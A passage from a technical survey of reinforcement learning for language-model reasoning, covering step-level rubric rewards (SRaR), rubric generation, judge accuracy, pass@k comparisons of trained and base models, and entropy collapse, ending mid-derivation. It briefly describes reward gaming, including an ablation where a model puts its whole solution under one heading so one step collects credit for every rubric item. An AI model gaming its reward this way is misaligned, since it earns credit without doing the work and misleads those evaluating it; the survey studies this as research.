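The PITFALL item covers subtracting S₁ instead of adding it. Suppose one of eight rollouts gets the first three steps right, then subtracts S₁ and ends with 5/3. Two of the eight reach the right answer. All eight meet item 1, six meet item 2, four meet item 3 and two meet item 4, and every rollout that meets an item also meets the ones before it. The judge matches each item to the step with the same number. No other rollout makes the subtraction error, and none of the eight earns the bonus.

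| Step | Right? | Advantage from the final answer only | Advantage from the share of SUGGEST items met | Advantage under SRaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.58 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| 2 | yes | −0.58 | +0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3 | yes | −0.58 | +0.45 | +0.42 |
| 4 | no | −0.58 | +0.45 | −3.15 |

Checking only the final answer penalises three good steps. The response-level rubric score rewards the wrong subtraction because the solution as a whole scores above the group's average. SRaR puts most of the penalty on the faulty step. Step 1 is right but still gets −0.58, because every rollout got it right and its step reward is therefore zero. The positive and negative advantages on that step cancel out across the group.

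If the mistake were in step 2 instead, the rubric would penalize the model twice for one error. Item 4 specifies the value 25/12, so the last step would also fail its item, even if its arithmetic followed correctly from the earlier mistake.

Separating the outcome and rubric parts only keeps errors in the rubric scores out of the outcome part. The step reward still adds directly to the advantage, and here it makes the advantage of step 3 positive even though the solution is wrong. Xie and colleagues' claim that the separation stops a model from inflating its advantage by gaming the rubric is therefore too strong.

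### Where the rubrics came from

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each problem, which were sorted into correct and flawed by checking them against the known answer. GPT-5 then used both labeled sets to write a rubric based on their differences. An earlier method, AutoRubric-R1V, drew its steps only from successful solutions, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). GPT-5 was told to write at most eight items per rubric, though some rubrics have as many as twelve. The SRaR dataset covers 16,560 problems, with an average of 4.6 SUGGEST, 1.3 PITFALL and 0.7 BONUS items per problem, plus one item for the final answer.

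The pitfalls come from GPT-5's mistakes, which may differ from those of the much smaller model in training. Gunjal and colleagues suspected that such a mismatch made their pitfalls useless. In SRaR, however, the pitfalls applied fairly often. In a sample of 100 solutions from training, wrong solutions triggered 24.2% of their PITFALL items and correct ones triggered 2.5%.

### Results on mathematics and code

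Xie and colleagues trained the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 200 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The baselines include RGR-GRPO (from *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*) and GRPO-VPS, which scores each step using the model's own probability of the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

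| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40% | 54.63% |
| GRPO | 58.54% | 61.65% |
| GRPO-VPS | 61.68% | 61.40% |
| RGR-GRPO | 63.24% | 67.73% |
| DAPO | 67.26% | 72.31% |
| Response-level rubric score | 68.96% | 73.06% |
| SRaR | 72.53% | 75.81% |

The response-level rubric score beat DAPO, which rewards final answers, by only 1.7 and 0.75 points. Step-level credit added another 3.6 and 2.75 points. The differences were smaller on four programming benchmarks, where SRaR beat the response-level score by 0.2 to 1.5 points and DAPO was slightly better on one.

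Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to solution length. With the 8B model, benchmarks with more steps per solution gained more, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six benchmarks. The 32B results don't fit this explanation. Minerva, the benchmark with the fewest steps, gained nothing at 8B but 6.6 points at 32B, while AIME 2025, with the most, gained 5.8 points at 8B and 0.8 at 32B. The Minerva score is also noisier than the AIME scores because it uses one answer per problem, while they average 32 answers per problem.

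Much of SRaR's benefit on AIME 2025 seems to come from preventing endless revision, or looping. SRaR reduced looping from 48.1% to 26.5% of responses. Among responses that did not loop, accuracy was about the same under the response-level score (53.4%) and SRaR (52.8%). The test cut responses off at 10,240 tokens, and in several published examples the looping model reached this limit before it gave an answer.

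There is little evidence that the reasoning itself improved. Xie and colleagues had a judge check every step of one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. SRaR got 14 answers right, all with error-free reasoning. The response-level method got 12 right, 10 of them with error-free reasoning. The untrained model got only 4 right, but its reasoning on those was also error-free.

Xie and colleagues report neither policy entropy nor pass@k, although their 32 answers per problem on three benchmarks would have been enough to estimate pass@32. Mang and colleagues report pass@k for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a rubric score for the whole reasoning. They counted a solution only if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both its reasoning sound and its answer correct. By that standard, the model solved 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% for a model trained on final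 answers. This suggests that rubric training can increase the number of problems a model solves with sound reasoning, at least compared with training on final answers. But a single mistaken approval by Gemini among the 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved.

### What the ablations show

Removing the comparison between rollouts sharply reduced SRaR's average accuracy, to 56.76%. The model also began to write its whole solution under one heading, where a single step could get credit for every rubric item. Merging the outcome and rubric rewards before computing the advantage lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

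Each type of item also worked on its own. SRaR averaged 71.39% with only SUGGEST items, 71.97% with only PITFALL items and 70.89% with only BONUS items. The BONUS result is strange because that reward is nearly always zero, yet the score was still 3.6 points above DAPO. About a third of the problems have no BONUS item, and in the sample of 100 training solutions, the correct ones met just 12.5% of those available and the wrong ones met none. Either detailed feedback on each step matters less than the method's design implies, or results vary considerably from run to run. The tables don't include error margins, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

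### Rubrics made from errors, and criteria for every problem

Two other methods from 2026 change what the criteria cover but keep one score per response. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) builds a long rubric for a whole field from mistakes that models have made. A language model reads wrong solutions alongside the correct answers and describes each error, adding a keyword and instructions for recognising it. The rubrics in the paper's classification tests had about 250 items each. A judge picks the keywords that fit a new solution and checks the solution against the items under them. The reward is 0 if any item applies and 1 otherwise.

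For reinforcement learning, Weir and colleagues collected 200 wrong solutions from Qwen3-4B, the model they were about to train, so the rubric lists mistakes that this model makes. Training with the rubric raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 5.5% to 15.2%, compared with 10.5% for the same judge without a rubric and 16.1% for checking against known answers. Penalising very short responses raised the rubric result to 19.9%, but the answer check did not get the same penalty, so the 19.9% and 16.1% scores are not comparable. Each score is the best at any point in training, which slightly overstates how well every method works. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software, the rubric-trained model solved 2 of 80 problems and the model trained with the judge alone solved none.

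Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, instead use the same kinds of criteria for every problem. The model must list the knowledge the problem requires, state a plan and then answer. If it gets stuck, it can add knowledge that it left out. The reward has three parts:

reward = (k + r)/n + a(1 − 0.3s) + c

Here n is the number of facts the problem requires, k is how many the model lists at the start and r is how many it adds later. The judge's score a, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model follows its plan, and s is 1 if the model skips the plan and jumps to the answer. The last term, c, is 1 for a correct answer.

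These criteria are less general than they sound, because GPT-5.1 wrote a list of required facts for each of about 32,000 training problems, and such a list is much like a rubric. The plan score doesn't depend on the plan's quality. The judge is told to compare the plan with the final answer, so it doesn't check the steps in between.

With the new reward, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved from 64.6% to 67.6% on average across ten science and medical benchmarks, while training on final answers alone brought it to 65.0%. On the three benchmarks graded with rubrics, training on final answers lowered the average from 61.2% to 59.6%, and the new reward raised it to 64.9%. Removing answer correctness from the reward lowered the score by only about one point. Chen, Xu and colleagues took their questions from the datasets that Gunjal and colleagues built, but did not compare their reward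 with one based on a separate rubric for each question, so it is unclear which is better.

### Whether a judge can find the mistake

Step-level credit is only useful if the judge can tell which step is wrong. Pandit and colleagues built a benchmark by having mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in leading 2025 models' solutions to olympiad-level problems. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect cases. The SRaR judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored 75% at deciding whether each step was right. When asked directly for the first wrong step, it scored only 46%. This rose to 66% when it labelled every step and the first one it marked wrong was taken as its answer.

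Judging is easier in SRaR because the rubric specifies what to look for and most of the problems are less difficult. Two of the SRaR researchers checked the judge's verdicts on 664 items. They agreed with it on whether an item applied 89.3% of the time, and on which step the item concerned 80.7% of the time. Some of the agreement on steps would arise by chance, since the solutions have few steps (an average of 3.6 on AIME 2025). Steps can also be more than a thousand tokens long, in which case a single mistake lowers the reward for the whole long step, much as a response-level score would.

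Making a judge stricter doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Zhou and colleagues adjusted a judge's internal activations to make it reject more steps, and it caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. Rubrics derived from errors have a similar effect. When Weir and colleagues tested one on mathematics, it raised the share of wrong solutions that the judge caught from 16% to 61%. Balanced accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 58.6%, which implies that the share of correct solutions the judge accepted fell from about 92% to 56%. The judge also struggled to find the listed errors in the solutions they came from, catching at most 66% of them in any field.

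SRaR training seems to tolerate a weak judge. The average was 71.00% with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 70.86% with a 30-billion-parameter one. Even with the smaller judge, SRaR scored 2 points above the response-level method. This may be partly because comparing rollouts removes any error that the judge makes equally on all of them.

### Valid solutions that the rubric did not foresee

A correct solution can take a route that none of GPT-5's solutions took. If the judge finds no step that relates to a missing SUGGEST item, the solution gets no points for that item but keeps its full outcome advantage. If the judge links the missing item to the nearest step, that step's reward falls. In the worked example, missing item 2 would lower the reward for step 2 by 1.73, because most of the group met that item, and a correct final answer adds exactly 1.73. A correct solution with a different but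 valid second step would therefore get no reinforcement for that step.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favour GPT-5's preferred methods, but they don't measure how often this penalises valid work. In their sample, correct solutions met 74.2% of the SUGGEST items. The unmet items may reflect other valid methods, skipped steps, lucky answers or judging errors. BONUS items can reward alternative methods, but only those already in the rubric.

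Other researchers try to make the criteria more flexible. Mang and colleagues instructed their rubric writer to allow for any valid method, but warn that a fixed scorer may undervalue new reasoning as the policy improves. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, tests a grading prompt that presents the reference solution as one sufficient approach among others. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) pairs a fixed rubric with a flexible one for correct but unusual solutions, and tests taking the higher of the two marks.

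Failed attempts are a related problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that gave almost no marks to some correct proofs because the model that wrote them had started with a wrong approach and then begun again. Human graders marked only the final argument. In their classification tests, Weir and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model summarise the steps that led to the final answer before the judge saw them. SRaR judges the full solution, so a failed first attempt can trigger a PITFALL item even if the model recovers. This may help explain why the SRaR model loops less, but it could also discourage the model from trying a second approach when the first fails.

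## Comparing trained models with their base models by pass@k

Ordinary training on final answers may also keep reinforcing the approaches that already work, so that a model stops trying others it needs for harder problems. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this by giving trained models and their base models hundreds of attempts at the same problems. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems. They concluded that RLVR in its current form makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ones. Others dispute that conclusion. The question matters for rubrics because a rubric written before training is one way to lead a model to answers it would rarely sample on its own.

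### Why rare solutions tend to stay rare

On-policy training can reinforce a solution only after the model has sampled it. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a correct one is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. On average, the problem has to come up 125 times before the model learns anything from it. One of the experiments by Yue and colleagues used 128 prompts per step from a set of 2,000. Over 450 steps, each problem would come up about 29 times. With eight rollouts each time, the rare solution would have about a 21% chance of appearing at least once.

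Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the general formula. If p is the model's success rate on a problem and G is the group size, the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

GRPO can learn from the final answers only when a group contains both correct and incorrect ones. If each of the G answers in a group has probability p of being correct, the group is most likely to be mixed at p = 0.5. For very small p, the probability of a mixed group is close to G × p, so a group four times as large is about four times as likely to be mixed. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k at large k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

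Training can also make a correct solution rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by geometry in 0.1%. In nearly every group of sampled attempts, only the algebra solutions will be rewarded. Training makes those more likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, geometry can become less likely. The model still solves this problem, but if it also comes to favor algebra on other problems, it can do worse on those that only geometry can solve.

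Yue and colleagues contrast this with programs that learned Go or Atari games through reinforcement learning, often from scratch, and kept improving without an obvious ceiling. A language model chooses among vastly more possible sequences, so it needs pretraining to write anything that could earn a reward. But pretraining also confines the model, because most responses very different from those it makes likely are nonsense and earn nothing.

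### The argument as a theorem

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, put the argument into mathematical form. They define a model's support on a prompt as the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. According to their theorem, training on the model's own samples can't enlarge this set:

support of the trained model ⊆ support of the base model

It follows that as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

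The theorem rules nothing out unless the base model gives some correct responses a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely happens, because the softmax function that produces token probabilities never outputs zero. Every response therefore has some chance of appearing, and with unlimited attempts both the base model and the trained model would solve every problem.

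The researchers therefore add a practical version, which counts only correct responses above a small cutoff, such as a probability of 1 in 10,000. For a correct response y below the cutoff, they derive a limit on its probability after one more update:

new probability of y ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × e^β × (τ + √(2δ))

Here τ is the cutoff, δ is the model's KL divergence from the base model before the update, β is how strongly the update favours reward, and γ is the share of deliberate exploration mixed in. Wu and colleagues argue that γ, β and δ are usually small, so the response's probability stays negligible.

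The formula doesn't support that conclusion for realistic values. With no exploration, β = 1, a cutoff of 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.38, so a response's probability could rise from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 3 without exceeding the limit. The divergence also covers the whole response, so a drift of 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 1 nat. At that point the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the probability.

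A further difficulty is that a model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one problem changes the probabilities of responses to others, including responses the model has never sampled. If the model learns to check a special case on easy problems, it may start checking that case on a problem it has never solved. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens often enough to matter.

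A later version of *The Invisible Leash* shows that if training found the optimal balance between reward and closeness to the base model, it would multiply the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor. With β = 3, for example, a success rate of 1% would rise to about 17%. No correct response would become less likely, so pass@k couldn't fall at any k. Any fall in pass@k must therefore come from something this ideal leaves out, such as the small number of samples or habits that carry over between problems.

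### What the comparison found

Yue and colleagues compared trained models, most of them already published, with their starting models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a version trained by GRPO. They also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had strong results on AIME 2024. For programming, they tested two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and for visual reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on geometry problems with diagrams. The programming and visual models were trained from models that had already been fine-tuned, because reinforcement learning on raw pretrained models is unstable in those fields.

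The researchers gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.6. They also used a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice of each token to the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one of the stronger trained models led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind at larger k. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

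The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a published extract from the results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

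For a controlled comparison, the researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with each of six algorithms, using 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives scores on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
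| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The headline conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. On the Omni-MATH test, where one point is only about eight problems, three of the six algorithms ended marginally above the base model at k = 256. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six did. The clear loss came with longer GRPO training, which left the model 5.2 points below its base, or about 43 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems. The model may have been overfitting to its 2,000 training problems. If so, a larger and more varied set might have reduced the loss.

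Adding a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the base model didn't preserve the base model's coverage either. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than in the run without it.

### Why the curves cross

The crossover can occur with only two models and two problems. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 20% of its attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. A third model, also trained, solves the first problem just as often but solves the second in 1% of its attempts.

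| Attempts (k) | Base: 0.2 and 0.2 | Trained: 0.9 and 0 | Trained: 0.9 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The base model overtakes both trained models by the fourth attempt. The two trained models still have similar scores at k = 16, so a test that stopped there would not show that one can no longer solve the harder problem while the other just solves it less often than before training. This difference matters for further training because a solution that appears in 1% of attempts can still turn up in a group and earn a reward.

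### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues also examined the responses themselves. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

The researchers had the base model and the trained model each write 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems, then measured the perplexity of every response under the base model. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the tokens higher probabilities, and it is 2 if every token has a probability of one half. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own responses, so the base model gave their tokens relatively high probabilities. From this and the overlap in solved problems, the researchers concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

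A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide the decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea whose first token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base model. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 0.7%. The base model could assign high probability to nearly all of the text and still almost never generate the idea.

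The researchers also checked the reasoning by hand, which gives more direct evidence. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they took the problems that each model solved in under 5% of its attempts and read every response with a correct answer. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems whose answers the model could occasionally guess without reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions to five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. So the base models' rare successes were mostly genuine, at least on these few problems.

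Distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled version had a higher pass@k at every k. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, whereas reinforcement learning is limited to those the model already has. The comparison is uneven because DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, far more data than most of the reinforcement learning runs used.

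Wu and colleagues later compared imitation with DAPO on the same base model. At k = 256, imitation scored higher on four of five mathematics benchmarks. The largest gap was on Minerva, where imitation scored 66.9% and DAPO scored 55.2%. At k = 1, DAPO scored higher on three of the five, including Minerva, and was level with imitation on the other two.

### Lucky guesses and checked reasoning

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model whose answers vary more gets more answers right by luck at large k, which inflates its score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that such lucky guesses explain the apparent advantage of base models. Their metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts a response only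 if both its chain of thought (the written reasoning) and its final answer are correct. Mang and colleagues applied the same standard to their rubric-trained model.

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers reported separate results for requiring at least one approval, a majority, or approval every time. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was also checked, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more reliable because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

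The effect was weaker on other benchmarks. The base model solved most of MATH500 and AMC 2023 within a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. Results on Minerva did not improve. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't carry over to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers.

The judge's errors could favour either model. If the judge wrongly approves 2% of flawed solutions, a model that writes 100 flawed solutions with the right answer has an 87% chance of getting credit for the problem. Such errors would favour the base model, so they can't explain the trained model's lead. But the judge could also reject the base model's sound reasoning because it is untidy or skips steps, which would favour the trained model. The researchers checked some verdicts by hand, but the main comparison covers only one pair of models.

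They also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let α be the probability of a correct answer after sound reasoning, β the probability after unsound reasoning, and s the share of responses with sound reasoning. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning gets a positive advantage on average:

average advantage of sound reasoning = (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and s = 0.2, sound reasoning gets about +1.46 on average and unsound reasoning about −0.36.

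This is consistent with the sampling argument. The theorem assumes a large group with a mixture of rewards, which the hardest problems don't provide. When s is close to zero, a group of eight or sixteen rollouts, as used in practice, will usually contain no sound solution to reinforce. The theorem also doesn't guarantee variety, since the model could increase its share of sound reasoning by repeating one method.

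### Sampling temperature

Comparing two models at the same temperature may be unfair to the trained one. Training usually concentrates its token probabilities, so its responses vary less than the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for Codex was much higher for 100 attempts than for one.

The top-p setting can make this worse. Suppose the base model chooses between two approaches with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 0.91 and 0.09, and both approaches remain available. If training shifts the original probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the same temperature changes them to about 0.975 and 0.025. The first approach alone now exceeds the 95% limit, so top-p removes the second. The trained model would then never take the second approach in the test, however many attempts it got, even though its probability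 before these settings are applied is still 0.1. This assumes the software applies the temperature before top-p, which is the usual order.

Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC 2023. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. An even fairer test would choose the best temperature and top-p for each model at each k.

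Token entropy can also mislead when it rises, because a model can vary its wording more while its final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues measured token entropy, the spread of next-token probabilities, and answer entropy, the spread of final answers over 32 attempts. DAPO-32B had higher token entropy than its base model (0.29 nats against 0.18) but lower answer entropy (0.61 against 1.61). Some of the fall in answer entropy comes from the model answering correctly more often, since a model that always gives the right answer has an answer entropy of zero.

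### Training for longer

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that the earlier studies stopped training too early and relied too heavily on mathematics, where base models may already have had heavy training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. On some puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection, they reported large improvements in pass@k even at large k.

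Long training runs need extra measures to stay stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose scores on programming problems suddenly dropped when training continued with the same settings. In other runs, progress stalled and the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The remedy was to replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimizer, which clears its running statistics about past updates. After each reset, the KL penalty measures drift from the new reference, so the model can move further from the original base model than it could with a fixed reference.

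Wu and colleagues compared the ProRL model with the model it was trained from, using up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On Reasoning Gym, some results favored the ProRL model and others favored the original.

| Task | Largest k | Base, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 4,096 | 0.0% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 100.0% |
| Moving boxes (boxnet) | 16,384 | 2.4% | 9.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% |
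| One-dimensional patterns | 2,048 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Family relationships | 1,024 | 14.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Power functions | 1,024 | 46.5% | 62.4% | 100.0% | 90.1% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 4.0% | 28.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

The trained model solves 88% of graph-colouring puzzles at the first attempt, while the base model needs thousands of attempts to reach a similar level. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition used. Someone limited to a hundred attempts would reasonably say that training had taught the model to solve these puzzles.

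Formatting also affected these comparisons. The base model often gave a right answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. The ProRL model had been trained on Reasoning Gym and generally used the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats, but without such corrections, better formatting could be mistaken for better reasoning. They suggest that real gains may come from combining steps that the base model already does fairly well individually but seldom gets all right in the same answer.

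Across 3,404 problems from 13 other benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, language and factual knowledge, the ProRL model lost 163 that the base model could solve and gained 36 that it could not. Both models solved 2,400 and neither solved 805. Five other trained models also lost more problems than they gained, though the difference was small for most. AceReason-7B, another Nvidia model, lost 56 and gained 28. Its developers had reported improvements in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench v6. On that benchmark at k = 2,048, Wu and colleagues measured a pass@k of 64.1% for the base model and 63.4% for the trained one, a difference of one problem.

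### A curriculum with a little outside help

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues reported larger gains at high k from a method that first looks for problems slightly too hard for the model. The model makes three sets of 256 attempts at every training problem to measure its difficulty. The researchers then pick some problems that the model solves only after dozens of attempts and some that it never solves. A teacher model writes a worked solution to each, and the model learns to imitate these solutions before ordinary GRPO continues on a suitable range of problems. The whole cycle runs three times, with 20 to 43 worked solutions in each round.

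The experiments tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models did not solve in 256 attempts. They also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, so the number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350.

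Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 above the base model's in seven of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. On MATH500, pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rose from 91.7% to 96.4% for Qwen3-8B.

Some of the figures may be unreliable. A distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 0% at pass@1 on AIME 2024 before training, although DeepSeek reported 86% for it at release. A low limit on response length could explain the 0%, and part of the improvement could then come from learning to finish sooner. Some counts of unsolved problems also don't match the benchmark scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

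Even if the gains are sound, they don't show that on-policy training alone can go beyond the base model. The worked solutions come from outside the model, and Cai and colleagues don't report results for the same solutions without reinforcement learning, or for the same curriculum without the solutions. Most likely, a few dozen examples can make some solutions common enough to be sampled and reinforced during GRPO. That is consistent with the sampling argument, and it is also the reason for using rubrics as guidance.

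### What pass@k can and can't show

Pass@k shows losses that don't appear in average accuracy. In programming, it is also hard to inflate by guessing, because a program has to pass every test. But when no checker can pick out the correct attempt, the trained model's better first answer is more useful to a user than a higher pass@k.

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails in all k attempts. After 256 failures, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the usual 95% standard, and after 8,192 failures as high as 0.037%. Chance can also make a problem count as solved in one run and unsolved in another. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, this will happen in 47% of pairs of runs of 8,192 attempts each. Some of the gains and losses that Wu and colleagues counted must have arisen this way. Chance alone would not produce 163 losses and 36 gains,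 but comparing two runs of the base model would show how many of each to attribute to chance.

In 2026, AI systems also solved open mathematical problems. Their proofs show what a trained model can do with many attempts, tools and checking. To find out whether the ability came from reinforcement learning or was already in the base model, researchers would have to test the base model with the same support.

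Pass@k doesn't work for medical advice or essays, which have no single right answer to check. The Best-of-N score used instead rises with N even if the answers don't differ in quality. If 100 answers all deserve 0.5 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.75 on average. Comparing two models at the same N removes this effect only if the judge's errors are equally large for both.

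## The loss of entropy during training

During training, researchers track entropy instead of pass@k, and in most runs it falls fast. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training added only 7% of the gain in score.

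### A law linking score to entropy

Cui and colleagues found that one formula described the relationship between the two curves in all their runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on validation problems, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The score falls linearly with exp(H), the effective number of equally likely tokens. Entropy cannot go below zero, where exp(H) is 1, so the formula implies a maximum score of b − a.

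If a is 0.5 and b is 0.95, the model scores 20% at an entropy of 0.4 nats and 40% at 0.1 nats. Its ceiling is 45%, so at 0.1 nats it can gain only 5 more percentage points, however long training continues.

The formula predicted scores for the next 200 training steps with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming, using constants estimated from the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so trainers might be able to predict a large model's final score from smaller models in the same family.

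A close fit doesn't show that models must lose entropy to gain accuracy. At these low values of H, exp(H) is nearly 1 + H, so the law is close to a straight line between two quantities that both change quickly and then level off. Cui and colleagues warn that the law may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models and with off-policy data.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level of 0.37 nats. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, and its entropy was still 0.31 nats at the end. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.0% with a final entropy of 0.02 nats. If the gain depended on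 losing entropy, the first model should have improved only slightly. The accuracy ceiling therefore seems to be a limit of training without entropy control rather than a fixed limit of the model.

### Why entropy falls

The explanation that Cui and colleagues give starts from how a model chooses a token. It computes a number called a logit for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If an update changes the logit of token a by Δz(a), its probability changes by approximately

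Δp(a) = p(a) × (Δz(a) − average Δz)

where the average is weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. Putting these changes into the definition of entropy gives

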